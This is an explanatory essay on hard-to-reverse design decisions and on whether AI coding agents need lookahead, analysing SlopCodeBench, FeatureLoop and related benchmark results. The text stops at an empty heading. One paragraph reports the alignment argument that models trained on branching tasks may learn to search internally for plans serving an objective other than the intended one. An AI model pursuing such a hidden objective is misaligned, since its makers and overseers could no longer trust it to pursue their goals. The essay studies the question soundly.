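# Decisions that are costly to undo in software and research work, and how often AI agents' tasks contain them

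## What makes a decision call for looking ahead

Most decisions in software and research work are easy to change. A programmer who picks a poor name for a variable can rename it in a minute. A few decisions are hard to undo, such as the architecture of a program, the interface that other people's code will call, the layout of stored data, or the one big experiment that a budget allows. A poor choice on one of these can look fine at first and cause trouble months later, when a lot of other work depends on it. AI agents are language models that work on a task over many steps, using tools such as a shell or a code editor. An agent can get through a long run of easily changed decisions by taking the best next step and fixing mistakes as they appear, but that may not be enough for decisions that are hard to undo.

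Software engineers have worried about such decisions for decades. In a column excerpted in *Fowler on Architecture* (Brodwall, 2003), the software author Martin Fowler includes Ralph Johnson's definition of architecture as "the decisions that you wish you could get right early in a project". Fowler explains that people want to get these things right early because they perceive them as hard to change. In another passage, quoted in Column2's *Irreversibility breeds complexity* (2006), he writes that an architect's job is largely to find ways to remove irreversibility from the design. Beck (2015), also writing about complexity in large systems, adds that decisions become prohibitively expensive when nobody can predict their effects and nobody can easily undo them.

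### The tab in Make

Make is a program from the 1970s that programmers still use to build software from its source files. It reads a text file of rules, in which each command normally has to start with a tab character. A line that starts with spaces looks the same on most screens but fails. In *Tabs and Makefile*, Make's author, Feldman (2015), recalls writing the program over a weekend and rewriting it the next. Feldman tried using Lex, a new tool for recognising patterns in text, had trouble with it, and fell back on a fixed pattern, a tab at the start of the line. Within a few weeks a dozen friends were using Make. Feldman already knew that the tab was a bad idea but did not want to disrupt them, and so "instead I wrought havoc on tens of millions". Another account by Feldman, which TUHS's *tabs vs spaces* (2021) reproduces from a book on Unix programming, says more briefly that the tab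 worked and stayed.

The tab rule was a *commitment*, a decision that later work builds on, making it harder to change over time. Its *reversal cost* is the work, compute or money needed to undo the decision and redo what people built on it. In the first week, reversing the rule would probably have taken Feldman about an hour. A few weeks later, it would also have annoyed a dozen friends, and eventually it would have meant changing an enormous number of strangers' files. The rule also had a *late cost*, a cost that no test or measurement shows at the time of the decision. Make worked, and testing whether it built programs correctly would not have revealed the later trouble.

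Taking the fixed pattern was a *greedy choice*, the option that looks best at the next step. *Lookahead* is choosing an action by working out its consequences several steps ahead as well as its immediate result. Feldman in effect chose greedily twice, and the second time is more instructive because the flaw was known by then and still easy to fix. Lookahead would have meant weighing the disruption to a dozen friends against the effect on everyone who might use the program later.

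### How irreversible is irreversible?

Changing Make was never strictly impossible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way, and that the idea of irreversibility remains poorly defined. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, allows for "many gradations" of irreversibility. For example, farmers who clear a primary forest cannot get it back, but a secondary forest may grow in its place that looks much the same but has a different ecology.

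In software and research, it is useful to measure the time and resources needed to reverse a decision against the size of the task. Ten hours of rework would ruin a task meant to take eight hours but barely affect a two-year project. Fixed budgets make mistakes harder to reverse. A team that has spent nine tenths of its processor time on one training run cannot repeat the run, even after an obvious mistake. Because reversibility is a matter of degree, any yes-or-no label for irreversible mistakes requires choosing a cutoff. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, applies such a label to its tasks.

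A decision can also become harder to undo without anybody noticing. In *Agile architecture myths 2*, Wirfs-Brock (2011) describes how decisions that look local on complex projects often have wider effects than expected. The way a programmer codes one small feature may set the style for later features, even when that style turns out to be wrong.

### Two designs

Suppose design A takes 2 hours to build and design B takes 5. With probability 0.5, a later requirement arrives that only B can meet, and whoever built A must then spend *s* hours switching. A greedy choice compares only the build times, so it is always A. Counting the possible switch, A takes an expected 2 + 0.5*s* hours, while B takes 5 in either case. Looking ahead therefore favors B when *s* is greater than 6.

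| Hours to switch (*s*) | Expected cost of A | Cost of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | A |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | equal |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | B |

More generally, if the requirement arrives with probability *p*, B is better when *p* × *s* exceeds the 3 extra hours that B takes at the start. At a probability of 0.1, the break-even value of *s* rises from 6 hours to 30. Preparing for an unlikely requirement is therefore justified only if the switch would take very long, which is why experienced engineers so often advise against building for needs that may never come.

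The switching cost probably won't stay constant, either. Suppose every hour of work built on A adds one hour to *s*. Then A was the right choice if the requirement turns up after two hours of further work, but B was if it turns up after ten. With these numbers, there is no reason to prefer B if the task ends within six hours of the choice. In a longer task, A could become costly to undo, though it won't necessarily.

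One run is weak evidence of whether an agent decided well. With *s* = 10, A takes 2 hours half the time and 12 hours the other half. An agent that picks A and gets lucky finishes three hours ahead of one that reasoned correctly and picked B. A benchmark would need many runs, or many tasks of the same type, to tell these agents apart.

### The worth of keeping a choice open

So far the designer has had to choose without knowing whether the requirement is coming. Suppose a phone call to the customer would settle that. With *s* = 10, the designer would then build B if the requirement is coming and A if it isn't, which takes 3.5 hours on average. That is 1.5 hours less than the best choice without the call, so the call is worth making if it takes less than 1.5 hours. With *s* = 2, the call is worthless because the designer would build A whatever the customer said. Even if the requirement were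 certain to come, building A and switching would take 4 hours, compared with 5 for B.

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known *option value*. The idea goes back to two 1974 papers on land and the environment, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

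The OECD chapter works through a similar forest with invented numbers. If the forest proves valuable, keeping it yields 320 and clearing it later yields 140. If it proves ordinary, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it later still yields 140. A government that commits today to preserving the forest for ever gets 320 or 60. A government that waits and then decides gets 320 or 140. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form:

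option value = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear])

E stands for the average over what might turn out to be true. The first term is the result of learning and then choosing, and the second is the result of choosing based on the averages alone. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns first can still make the choice they would have made otherwise. Fisher stresses that postponing has value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting.

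Delay is not always right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, repeat Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking, because irreversibility only reduces its benefits. They also separate information that arrives independently of the action from information that only the action can produce. An oil company may not find out whether a field holds commercial quantities until it drills exploratory wells, which strengthens the case for drilling some. In software, a team can ask a customer questions whatever the design, but some performance problems show up only in a prototype. Waiting also has drawbacks. Wirfs-Brock objects to the agile advice to leave decisions to the "last responsible moment" partly because decisions take time to reach everyone on a complex project, and partly because the habit can lull people into thinking there will always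 be time to change.

### Four tests

A decision gives an advantage to lookahead, as distinct from some other virtue, when it passes four tests.

- The cost is late. If a failing test exposes the problem within minutes, an agent that only ever takes the best next step will see it and avoid it.
- The decision is costly to reverse, relative to the task. Otherwise the agent can take the cheap option and correct it later, as with *s* = 2 above.
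- The cost is foreseeable at the time. Somebody with the information then available could have made a rough estimate of *p* and *s*. Where nobody could, a good outcome rewards luck, or a general habit of keeping designs flexible.
- No standard rule already settles the matter. Most engineers know to keep passwords out of source code. Following that advice prevents a late and expensive problem, but it takes knowledge and no working out of consequences.

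People most often skip the last of these, and it probably rules out the most cases. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) observe in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, whereas the best chess and Go programs at the time searched explicitly through possible continuations. A tic-tac-toe player who follows simple rules can therefore seem far-sighted without looking ahead.

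Make's tab easily passes the first two tests. It only partly passes the test of foreseeability, because Feldman knew the tab rule was bad but could hardly have expected it to affect tens of millions of people. There may not have been a standard rule for such choices in the 1970s. There is something close to one now, partly because of Make, and a designer who has heard the story can avoid the mistake from memory. The result of the fourth test therefore depends on when the decision is made and who makes it. Language models have read a great deal of engineering advice, so they may simply recall the answer to a decision that would force a junior programmer to think ahead.

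### What greedy choice costs an agent

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, built a setting in which early choices matter a great deal. The agent answers a question by following links such as "born in" through a graph of facts, from the entity named in the question to the entity that answers it. The researchers guaranteed that a correct path existed and let the agent see the available links. They also identified traps, which are first moves that score well on immediate relevance but leave the agent much further from the answer or unable to reach it.

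Agents that took the best-scoring link at each step chose a trap on their first move 55.6% of the time. They first went wrong at step 1.6 on average, and after that they reached the answer in only 5.4% of cases. Keeping several promising paths open at once, still ranked by immediate scores, raised the trap rate to 71.9%. Agents that simulated a couple of steps before each move fell into a trap 23.6% of the time, first went wrong at step 2.8 on average, and recovered in 22.4% of cases. When the researchers forced a correct first move, the differences between the strategies disappeared.

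This is good evidence of how much worse greedy choice does where traps are common. Because the design imposed the greedy rule, it is only weak evidence that agents choose greedily when left alone. The paths were also short, typically one to four links on two of the three question sets, and the models, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, are old. Looking only a little way ahead can also fail. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can miss every reward if the rewards all lie just beyond that point.

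Newer results from more forgiving settings look different. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents searched for a coin in a nine-room grid and moved objects around a simulated house. Some agents guessed the missing facts and planned all the way to the goal, while others planned a short stretch at a time using only what they had observed. Both reached similar accuracy. The guessers made more failed attempts in most settings, but in the coin task they needed about 40% fewer model calls when they had useful statistics about the layout. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites a similar tie on well-defined data tasks. In the coin search, a wrong guess leads to one rejected move, after which the agent replans from its current position. No later work depends on the mistake, so there is almost nothing to undo,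 and a tie is roughly what the two-design calculation would predict.

A task can have many steps and still need little lookahead. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) studied 155 game-like environments lasting 10 to 200 steps. One very crude strategy is to rate each possible move by the average score that follows if all later moves are random, then take the top-rated move. This strategy was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. A standard learning algorithm found an optimal strategy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. Laidlaw and colleagues call the depth of search that a task requires its "effective horizon", and in most of these environments it was far shorter than the task.

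Hubinger and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that diverse, branching tasks favour models that learn to search internally through possible plans, and that such a model might search for plans that serve a different objective from the one its makers trained it on. This argument is why researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, care whether tasks call for looking ahead. The number of hours a task takes a skilled human does not show whether it calls for looking ahead, since forty hours of work may consist of small steps that anyone could correct along the way.

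## Agents that must extend their own code: SlopCodeBench

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one complete specification and grade the result once, so the agent never has to build on its own poor design. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to keep extending their own programs. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight *checkpoints*, stages at which new requirements arrive and the researchers test the agent's code. There are 196 checkpoints in total, up from 93 across 20 problems in the first version.

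The specifications describe only a program's external behavior, such as the commands a user can type and the output each should produce. The agent chooses the files, functions and data structures. It works from the specification and a few examples, and never sees the tests or their results. After each checkpoint, the agent starts a new session with the newest specification and its existing files, but without the earlier conversation.

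These rules exist because a visible test or a required function name could reveal a good design, and replacing the agent's code with a model solution between checkpoints would keep its early decisions from causing trouble later. Orlanski and colleagues also discarded draft problems that didn't meaningfully test design decisions, so the benchmark can't show how common such decisions are in ordinary work.

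### Five checkpoints of a code search tool

In one of the problems, `code_search`, the agent must write a command-line tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool reads a folder of Python files and a list of rules, then prints every match. A rule contains either an exact piece of text or a regular expression, a standard notation for patterns in text. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++.

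The third checkpoint adds rules that match the structure of code. A rule might find every call to `print` that has one argument, whatever the argument is. To apply these rules, the tool must parse each file into a syntax tree, which represents how the parts of the code nest. The fourth checkpoint adds rules that select particular parts of the tree, and automatic fixes that rewrite the matching code. The fifth adds support for Go, Rust and Java.

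Orlanski and colleagues argue that an agent that hard-codes Python at the first checkpoint faces "cascading rewrites" at the second and fifth, while one that builds an extensible interface for parsers does not. Their specifications allow a rough check of this claim. A program for the first checkpoint needs to assume Python in about four places: the filter for files ending in `.py`, the check on which languages a rule may name, the default when a rule names none, and the language printed with each match. All four have to change at the second checkpoint, but this is a small job because exact text and regular expressions work the same way in every language.

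The fifth checkpoint could take much more work, mainly because of what the agent did at the third and fourth. If it wrote separate code for each language for structural matching, selection and fixes, adding three languages would require nine new pieces of code. If the languages shared the code for those features and each had its own parser, adding three would require only three new parsers. By the third checkpoint the agent already had three languages to support, so it had good reason to expect more.

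Orlanski and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that a search program built around regular expressions works until it has to support structural patterns and then needs a complete rewrite. This seems overstated for `code_search`, because the old kinds of rule remain in use. The program still needs its regular-expression code, as well as the code that finds files, loads rules and prints matches. The agent has to add a second way of matching, which is a lot of work under any design.

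### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Besides correctness, the benchmark tracks two properties of the code. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. The calculation uses cyclomatic complexity, or CC, which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly one plus its number of branches. Each function *f* has a mass:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √(lines of code in *f*)

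Erosion is the total mass of the functions with a CC above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. Here is an invented program with three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search files | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| Load rules | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Print matches | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Only the search function has a CC above 10, so erosion is 72/100, or 0.72. If the programmer splits that function at an arbitrary point into two 18-line functions with CCs of 7 and 6, erosion drops to zero, although the program's design has hardly changed.

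*Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that does both counts once. If a 200-line program has 50 wasteful lines and 40 duplicated lines, with 10 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 80/200, or 0.4.

### What happened to the agents

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, passed 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%) by the strict standard, which requires the code to pass every test so far, including *regression tests*, the tests from earlier checkpoints. By more lenient standards, it passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints (its isolated rate) and all the tests of behaviour that the specification explicitly describes at 66.8% (its core rate). So at about 39%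 of checkpoints, it built the main feature but got some detail wrong.

Results got worse as the problems went on. Across the models, the core rate fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times, even though agents were changing a much smaller proportion of their code by then. Erosion increased in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

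For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks, at 13,667 points in their histories. The agents' code had twice the erosion (0.68 compared with 0.34) and 2.3 times the verbosity (0.44 compared with 0.19). Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the agents' average. Erosion also grew about five times faster in the agents' code, by 0.026 per checkpoint compared with 0.005 per sampled change in the human projects. The difference in levels is convincing, but the difference in speed is harder to interpret, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while successive samples from a human project may be months apart and come from a much larger program.

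All these figures describe models that are several releases old. In October 2026, the leaderboard on *SlopCode Bench*, a page by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the project, still had GPT 5.5 in first place and included no later models. It gave GPT 5.5 a strict rate of 14.29%, one checkpoint fewer than in the paper. In November, Snorkel AI's *agentic Coding LEADERBOARDS* also had GPT 5.5 first on SlopCodeBench, although it ranked newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on other benchmarks. Newer models may well do better on SlopCodeBench, so 14.8% should not be taken as the current limit.

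### Asking for a plan first

Asking agents to plan might help if they create trouble by failing to think ahead. Orlanski and colleagues tried two alternative prompts on three OpenAI models. The plan-first prompt told the agent to plan what it needed to implement, write a simple solution, make it fully correct, and then refactor it, which means tidying the code without changing what it does. The anti-slop prompt listed good practices and warned against bad habits such as giant functions, heavy nesting and comments that a human wouldn't write, but it had no planning step.

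| Model | Strict rate: plain prompt | Anti-slop | Plan-first | Erosion: plain prompt | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Both prompts produced cleaner code from the start, but it generally deteriorated about as fast as before. The one exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved over the course of a problem under the anti-slop prompt. The prompts raised the cost of a checkpoint by 12.1% on average.

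GPT 5.5 had the largest drop in correctness with the plan-first prompt, from 29 strictly passed checkpoints to 16. This is weak evidence that planning does harm, because there was only one run per prompt and GPT 5.5's core rate rose slightly, from 66.8% to 67.3%. The number of problems on which it strictly passed at least one checkpoint fell from 18 to 11, which probably accounts for most of the loss. This suggests that the agent made more small mistakes early on, which then kept causing regression tests to fail.

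The experiment also provides little evidence about lookahead. The plan-first prompt included instructions to plan for the requirements the agent already had, but not to guess which requirements might come next or estimate how hard it would be to switch designs. It also shared many style rules with the anti-slop prompt, and those rules may account for the entire drop in erosion.

### Are early decisions to blame?

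Orlanski and colleagues attribute the decline to small structural choices that add up over time. They may be right, but the strict rate is poor evidence for this. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of passing all the new tests at each checkpoint, regardless of the state of its code, and never repairs an old failure. It would complete a five-checkpoint problem about 1% of the time, and its average strict rate would be 13%. Ordinary mistakes could therefore produce a strict rate in the low teens and almost no completed problems, even if every design were good.

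The fall in the core rate is better evidence because core tests don't include the regression tests. But the rate may fall just because later requirements are harder. For example, the third checkpoint in `code_search` needs a parser, unlike the first. Crashes also lower the later scores, because when an agent crashes, all the problem's remaining checkpoints count as failures.

Program length could also explain the rising cost, since an agent with no memory has to read more code each time the program grows. Length had a correlation of 0.50 with the cost of the next checkpoint, compared with 0.17 for erosion. Erosion had almost no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.02), which suggests that eroded code was not a major cause of later failures.

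Erosion can also result from late decisions. In a problem called `forge`, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that read the command-line options with Python's standard library. By the eighth checkpoint, it had replaced the library call with a hand-written loop, in which seven options each had their own near-identical pair of branches. The function had grown to 240 lines and its CC had risen from 13 to 92, which made its mass about 18 times larger. Tidying the code a little at almost any later checkpoint would have prevented this, but a better decision at the first would not have, because the original design was fine.

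*Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (Sagenschneider, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison of designs. Claude Opus 4.8 added the same 60 business rules, one at a time, to two versions of a small web application. One version used Spring, a popular Java framework, and the agent could keep adding rules to the same piece of code. The other used OfficeFloor, a framework in which each rule becomes a new function in a chain. Sagenschneider ran each version ten times under each of five conditions, which ranged from the request alone to a review of every change by a second AI agent.

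Over the last twelve changes, the agent got the new rule right at least 98% of the time in every condition. But it passed all the accumulated tests only 3% to 33% of the time, because it kept breaking old rules. Spring did better in two of the conditions and OfficeFloor in three, so neither the concentrated nor the spread-out design prevented this problem.

Extending the Spring version also cost $0.15 less and took 48 seconds less per change, on average. When a fresh agent read the finished code and tried to list the rules, it recovered slightly more of them from the Spring version. One would expect the opposite if putting everything in one place were a serious early mistake.

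Sagenschneider also calculated SlopCodeBench's erosion measure for both versions, and in four of the five conditions it didn't reliably distinguish them. The measure doesn't account for where complexity is located, which might matter a great deal to whoever makes the next change. Under the bare request, 62% of the Spring version's mass in highly complex functions was in the one class, or group of functions, that had to be edited for every new rule. In the OfficeFloor version, none of this mass was in the equivalent place.

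Sagenschneider created OfficeFloor, so results favouring Spring are more believable than results favouring OfficeFloor would have been. But language models have been trained on far more Spring code, which could explain why Spring was cheaper. Sixty changes to one part of one application may also be too few for the concentrated design to become a burden.

An early decision could nevertheless spread through a program because later sessions copy it. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to add a feature to a small web application and studied how they chose between two equally valid options, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. When the code had no relevant examples, the agents almost always chose the same option. When all the existing code used the other option, they used it too in 359 of 360 trials. The instructions told the agents to follow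 existing conventions, which must account for some of this.

Nearby code influenced the agents much more than the rest of the application did. Agents adopted the less popular option 96% of the time when three files dealing with the same kind of data used it, and 4% of the time when the three files dealt with a different kind of data.

An agent on SlopCodeBench starts each checkpoint with only its own old code and the new specification, so it probably copies its earlier choices in much the same way. This gives the first design a lot of influence but doesn't necessarily make it hard to reverse. In a separate experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a written rule that gave a new option priority over the existing code changed the agents' choice in 59 of 60 trials, while a code example without the rule changed it in only 38 of 60. These were small choices that affected one new feature, and restructuring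 a whole program would be much harder. But for small choices, an agent might avoid much of the problem by leaving itself a note.

A more direct experiment would stop a run at the third checkpoint and replace the agent's code with a better-designed program that passes the same tests. The same agent would then continue from both versions. Any difference in cost or correctness would measure how much the agent's early decisions hurt its later work. No run on SlopCodeBench does this. Another approach is to let agents see later requirements in advance, as in the benchmark FeatureLoop.

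### Applying the four tests

Even the example Orlanski and colleagues chose to illustrate costly design decisions fails at least one of the four tests. The table compares it with three other decisions from the benchmark, the last of which is a hypothetical choice in the `metric_transform_lang` problem. All the verdicts are rough judgements.

| Decision | Late cost? | Costly to reverse? | Foreseeable? | No standard rule? |
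|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume Python throughout (`code_search`) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Write each feature separately for each language (`code_search`) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Put all option handling in one function (`forge`) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Scatter a program's running state across many functions (`metric_transform_lang`) | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Probably |

Problems that appear late are easy to find in SlopCodeBench, partly because agents never see the tests. Even an ordinary bug that would take a minute to fix can go unnoticed for several checkpoints, so a late failure is not in itself a sign of bad design.

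The programs are small, which limits the time and money needed to reverse a decision. GPT 5.5 spent an average of six minutes and $1.51 on each checkpoint, so a five-checkpoint program takes it about half an hour and $7.55. An agent with a hopeless design could start again for roughly the same time and money. An article by Snorkel AI includes the complaint that badly tangled code can take more work to understand than to rewrite. Starting again would still double the cost of the task, and because the agent receives only the newest specification, it would have to work out the earlier requirements from the code it was about to throw away.

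A programmer reading the first specification of `code_search` could easily have foreseen that later ones would add more languages. Each rule can include a list of languages, but Python is the only one allowed. Each match must also report its language, which is always Python.

Most of these decisions also fail the fourth test, because a short list of rules works well enough to leave little for lookahead to add. Keeping language-specific details in one place and avoiding enormous functions are both textbook advice. The anti-slop prompt, which consists largely of such advice, cut GPT 5.5's erosion by more than half, a larger reduction than the plan-first prompt achieved.

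`metric_transform_lang` is a better candidate. The agent must build an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for a small language that processes streams of events. The interpreter must also be able to stop partway through the data and resume later. If this requirement arrives near the end, as its place in Snorkel AI's description suggests, an agent that had stored running totals in variables throughout the program might have to change nearly every function to save and restore them. Thinking ahead could avoid that rework, as long as something in the earlier specifications gave the agent a reason to expect the requirement.

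## Does seeing later requirements in advance help? FeatureLoop

An agent on SlopCodeBench never knows what the next checkpoint will require. If its early design decisions largely determine how the later work goes, an agent that knows every requirement from the start should do better, because it can choose a design that suits them all. FeatureLoop, a benchmark that Tencent researchers released in October 2026, comes close to testing this. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) presented the same 61 tasks to 12 models in three ways, for a total of 2,196 runs.

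Each of the 61 tasks adds features to one of 34 open-source projects. The tasks have two to eight stages, though 33 have only two. Hidden tests check all the new requirements and the project's existing features. A run succeeds only if the final code passes every test.

The final requirements are always the same, but the agent learns about them differently:

- With the full specification, the agent receives everything in its first message and does all the work in one session.
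- With requests one by one, the agent works on the first request until it decides it has finished, then receives the next. It keeps its files and the conversation, but nobody tells it about failures.
- With corrections added, a separate model also reports failures, describing at most two problems per message. The agent gets up to two attempts at repairs before the next request arrives.

### Six stages of a drawing program

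One task extends Excalidraw, a program for drawing diagrams in a web browser. It combines five requests that users had posted publicly. Feng and colleagues also judged whether an agent could have foreseen each later stage from the earlier ones.

| Stage | New requirement | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A "Grow" menu offers to create a connected shape or convert the selected one | Given at the start |
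| 2 | Creating a shape adds exactly one shape and one arrow, attached at both ends | Yes, and safe to build early |
| 3 | The arrow bends, and follows the shapes when the user drags them | Weakly suggested |
| 4 | Converting a shape keeps its text, style and arrows | Yes, and safe to build early |
| 5 | Shapes can have blur effects, on screen and in exported images | No |
| 6 | A shape can crop what lies above it to its own outline, and this works together with blur and arrows | No |

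Stages 2 and 4 mostly make the menu items from the first stage work properly. An agent that builds these stages early is finishing the first stage's work, which takes little lookahead.

Advance knowledge could matter most in stages 5 and 6, which both change how the program draws shapes on screen and in exported images. An agent that adds blur separately in each place may have to revisit them all to add cropping, whereas one with the full specification could write a shared drawing step that handles both effects. But an agent working on the menu has no reason to expect either effect, so trying to guess later requirements probably wouldn't help here.

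### Agents did better with less advance knowledge

Across the 12 models, agents succeeded in 40.3% of runs when given the full specification, 51.6% when given requests one by one, and 64.1% with corrections added. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate in all three settings. For the first two settings, the table also gives the average number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

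| Model | Full specification | One by one | With corrections | Tokens per run: full | Tokens per run: one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 1.55 million | 8.22 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7% | 57.4% | 70.5% | 11.47 million | 14.18 million |
| Hy4-Preview | 47.5% | 52.5% | 68.9% | 7.34 million | 13.19 million |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% | 1.93 million | 2.29 million |
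| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% | 6.91 million | 12.09 million |

Every model did better when given requests one at a time than when given the full specification. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.1 to 18.6, accounting for the choice of projects). If agents' main problem were not knowing the requirements early, one would expect the opposite.

Out of 732 pairings of a model with a task, 130 succeeded only with requests one by one and 47 succeeded only with the full specification. Many of those 47 could be luck rather than a benefit of seeing later requirements in advance. When Feng and colleagues added corrections, 119 pairings went from failure to success, but in 57 of those the successful agent never received a correction. Those agents had the same kind of instructions as the ones that failed, so chance probably explains most of the difference. With only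 one run per pairing in each setting, there is no way to tell which tasks early knowledge helped with.

### More turns and a narrower focus

These results don't show that seeing later requirements in advance is useless, because the settings also differ in other ways. An agent given the full specification has one session and decides when to stop. When requests arrive one at a time, the agent gets a new turn for each stage, which focuses it on a small piece of work and gives it more chances to notice that something is broken.

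FeatureLoop is missing a control that would separate these effects. The agent would see all the requirements at the start, then work through the same stages in the same number of turns, with each message telling it which part to finish next. If this control succeeded in *C* percent of runs, the 11.3-point gain would split into two parts:

51.6 − 40.3 = (*C* − 40.3) − (*C* − 51.6)

The first bracket is the benefit of extra turns and a narrower focus, and the second is the benefit of knowing the later requirements. If *C* were 60, the extra turns and narrower focus would add 19.7 points, and knowing the later requirements would add 8.4. If *C* were 51.6, knowing them would add nothing, and if *C* were lower than that, the long specification would be a distraction. FeatureLoop's results are consistent with all three possibilities.

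GPT-6 Astra used 5.3 times as many tokens when it received requests one by one, although this probably overstates the extra work, since an agent has more to reread in a longer conversation. More computation can't fully explain the improvement, because Grok 4.6 gained the same 9.8 points as GPT-6 Astra while using only 19% more tokens. A narrower focus may therefore account for much of the benefit.

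The advantage of staged requests also disappears in the nine TypeScript tasks, six of which have at least five stages. Agents succeeded in 13 of 108 runs when given the full specification and 11 of 108 when given requests one at a time. Seeing later requirements in advance might matter more in these longer tasks and offset the benefit of extra turns. But the numbers are small, and most of these tasks were so hard that neither setting helped much.

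In the *SWE-Clar* (2026) benchmark, agents build new software for a client whose initial requirements are incomplete. Both models tested did better when they asked all their questions before writing any code than when they could keep asking as they worked. Early information could plausibly matter more here than in FeatureLoop, because agents starting a new program choose its architecture themselves, while in FeatureLoop a project's maintainers have already made the biggest decisions. However, the agents that asked first also scored higher on clarification, so they may have done better because they learned more about the requirements rather than because they learned them sooner.

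Another reason not to generalise from FeatureLoop is that its changes are small. By the final stage, the researchers' own solutions had added or deleted an average of 338 lines. An agent that makes a poor choice in a change of that size can usually redo it without much work.

### How much could an agent have foreseen?

Feng and colleagues examined all 147 groups of requirements that arrive after the first stage. For each group, an AI agent first read what a developer would have known just before the requirements arrived and listed up to three likely next steps. It then saw the actual requirements and judged how foreseeable they had been. One of the researchers reviewed every judgement.

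| What earlier requests supported | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The direction and the exact behaviour, with little risk in building it early | 16 | 10.9% |
| The direction, but the exact behaviour was unclear | 25 | 17.0% |
| The direction and the exact behaviour, but a wrong guess would be costly | 1 | 0.7% |
| Neither, because the requirement depended on new information | 85 | 57.8% |
| Only a weak hint, or otherwise in between | 20 | 13.6% |

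Earlier requests supported the general direction of 42 groups, but an agent could safely have built only 16 of them early. Telling a weak hint from a natural next step takes judgement, and the researchers had only medium confidence in more than half of their labels.

They also recorded that, for 40 of the 147 groups, a premature guess could have committed the project to a default, file format or shared behaviour that would take a lot of work to change. Decisions about these requirements are the most likely to be hard to reverse. According to the individual labels, only eight of the 40 followed a direction that earlier requests supported. A separate label for how much work a requirement takes marks at least six of the 42 foreseeable groups as needing an architectural change. By either count, about one later requirement in twenty was both reasonably foreseeable and likely to benefit from careful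 early design. The tests for late costs and standard rules would probably remove some of these.

Many later requirements have little to do with the earlier ones. In 32 groups, the new requirement shares only the project or product with the previous one. For example, one task asks for checks on a web server's modules and then for a function that formats lengths of time. Even a bad design for the first part should make the second little harder.

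Agents sometimes built things before anyone asked for them. In the setting with corrections, the 16 safe groups already worked before the request in 44 of 179 cases (24.6%), while groups that depended on new information did in only one of 956. Even the 44 cases are weak evidence of lookahead, because the previous request already implied some of those requirements, so a thorough agent would meet them without thinking about the future.

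Requirements weren't easy just because they were foreseeable. When agents hadn't already built one of the 16 safe groups before it was requested, their first attempt after the request was correct only 50.0% of the time, compared with 77.3% for groups that depended on new information. The comparison is a little unfair because the agents had already built some of the easier safe groups, but counting those as successes only raises the figure to about 62%. Foreseeable requirements tend to continue earlier work, so faults in that work may also affect them more.

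### Stages that depend on each other

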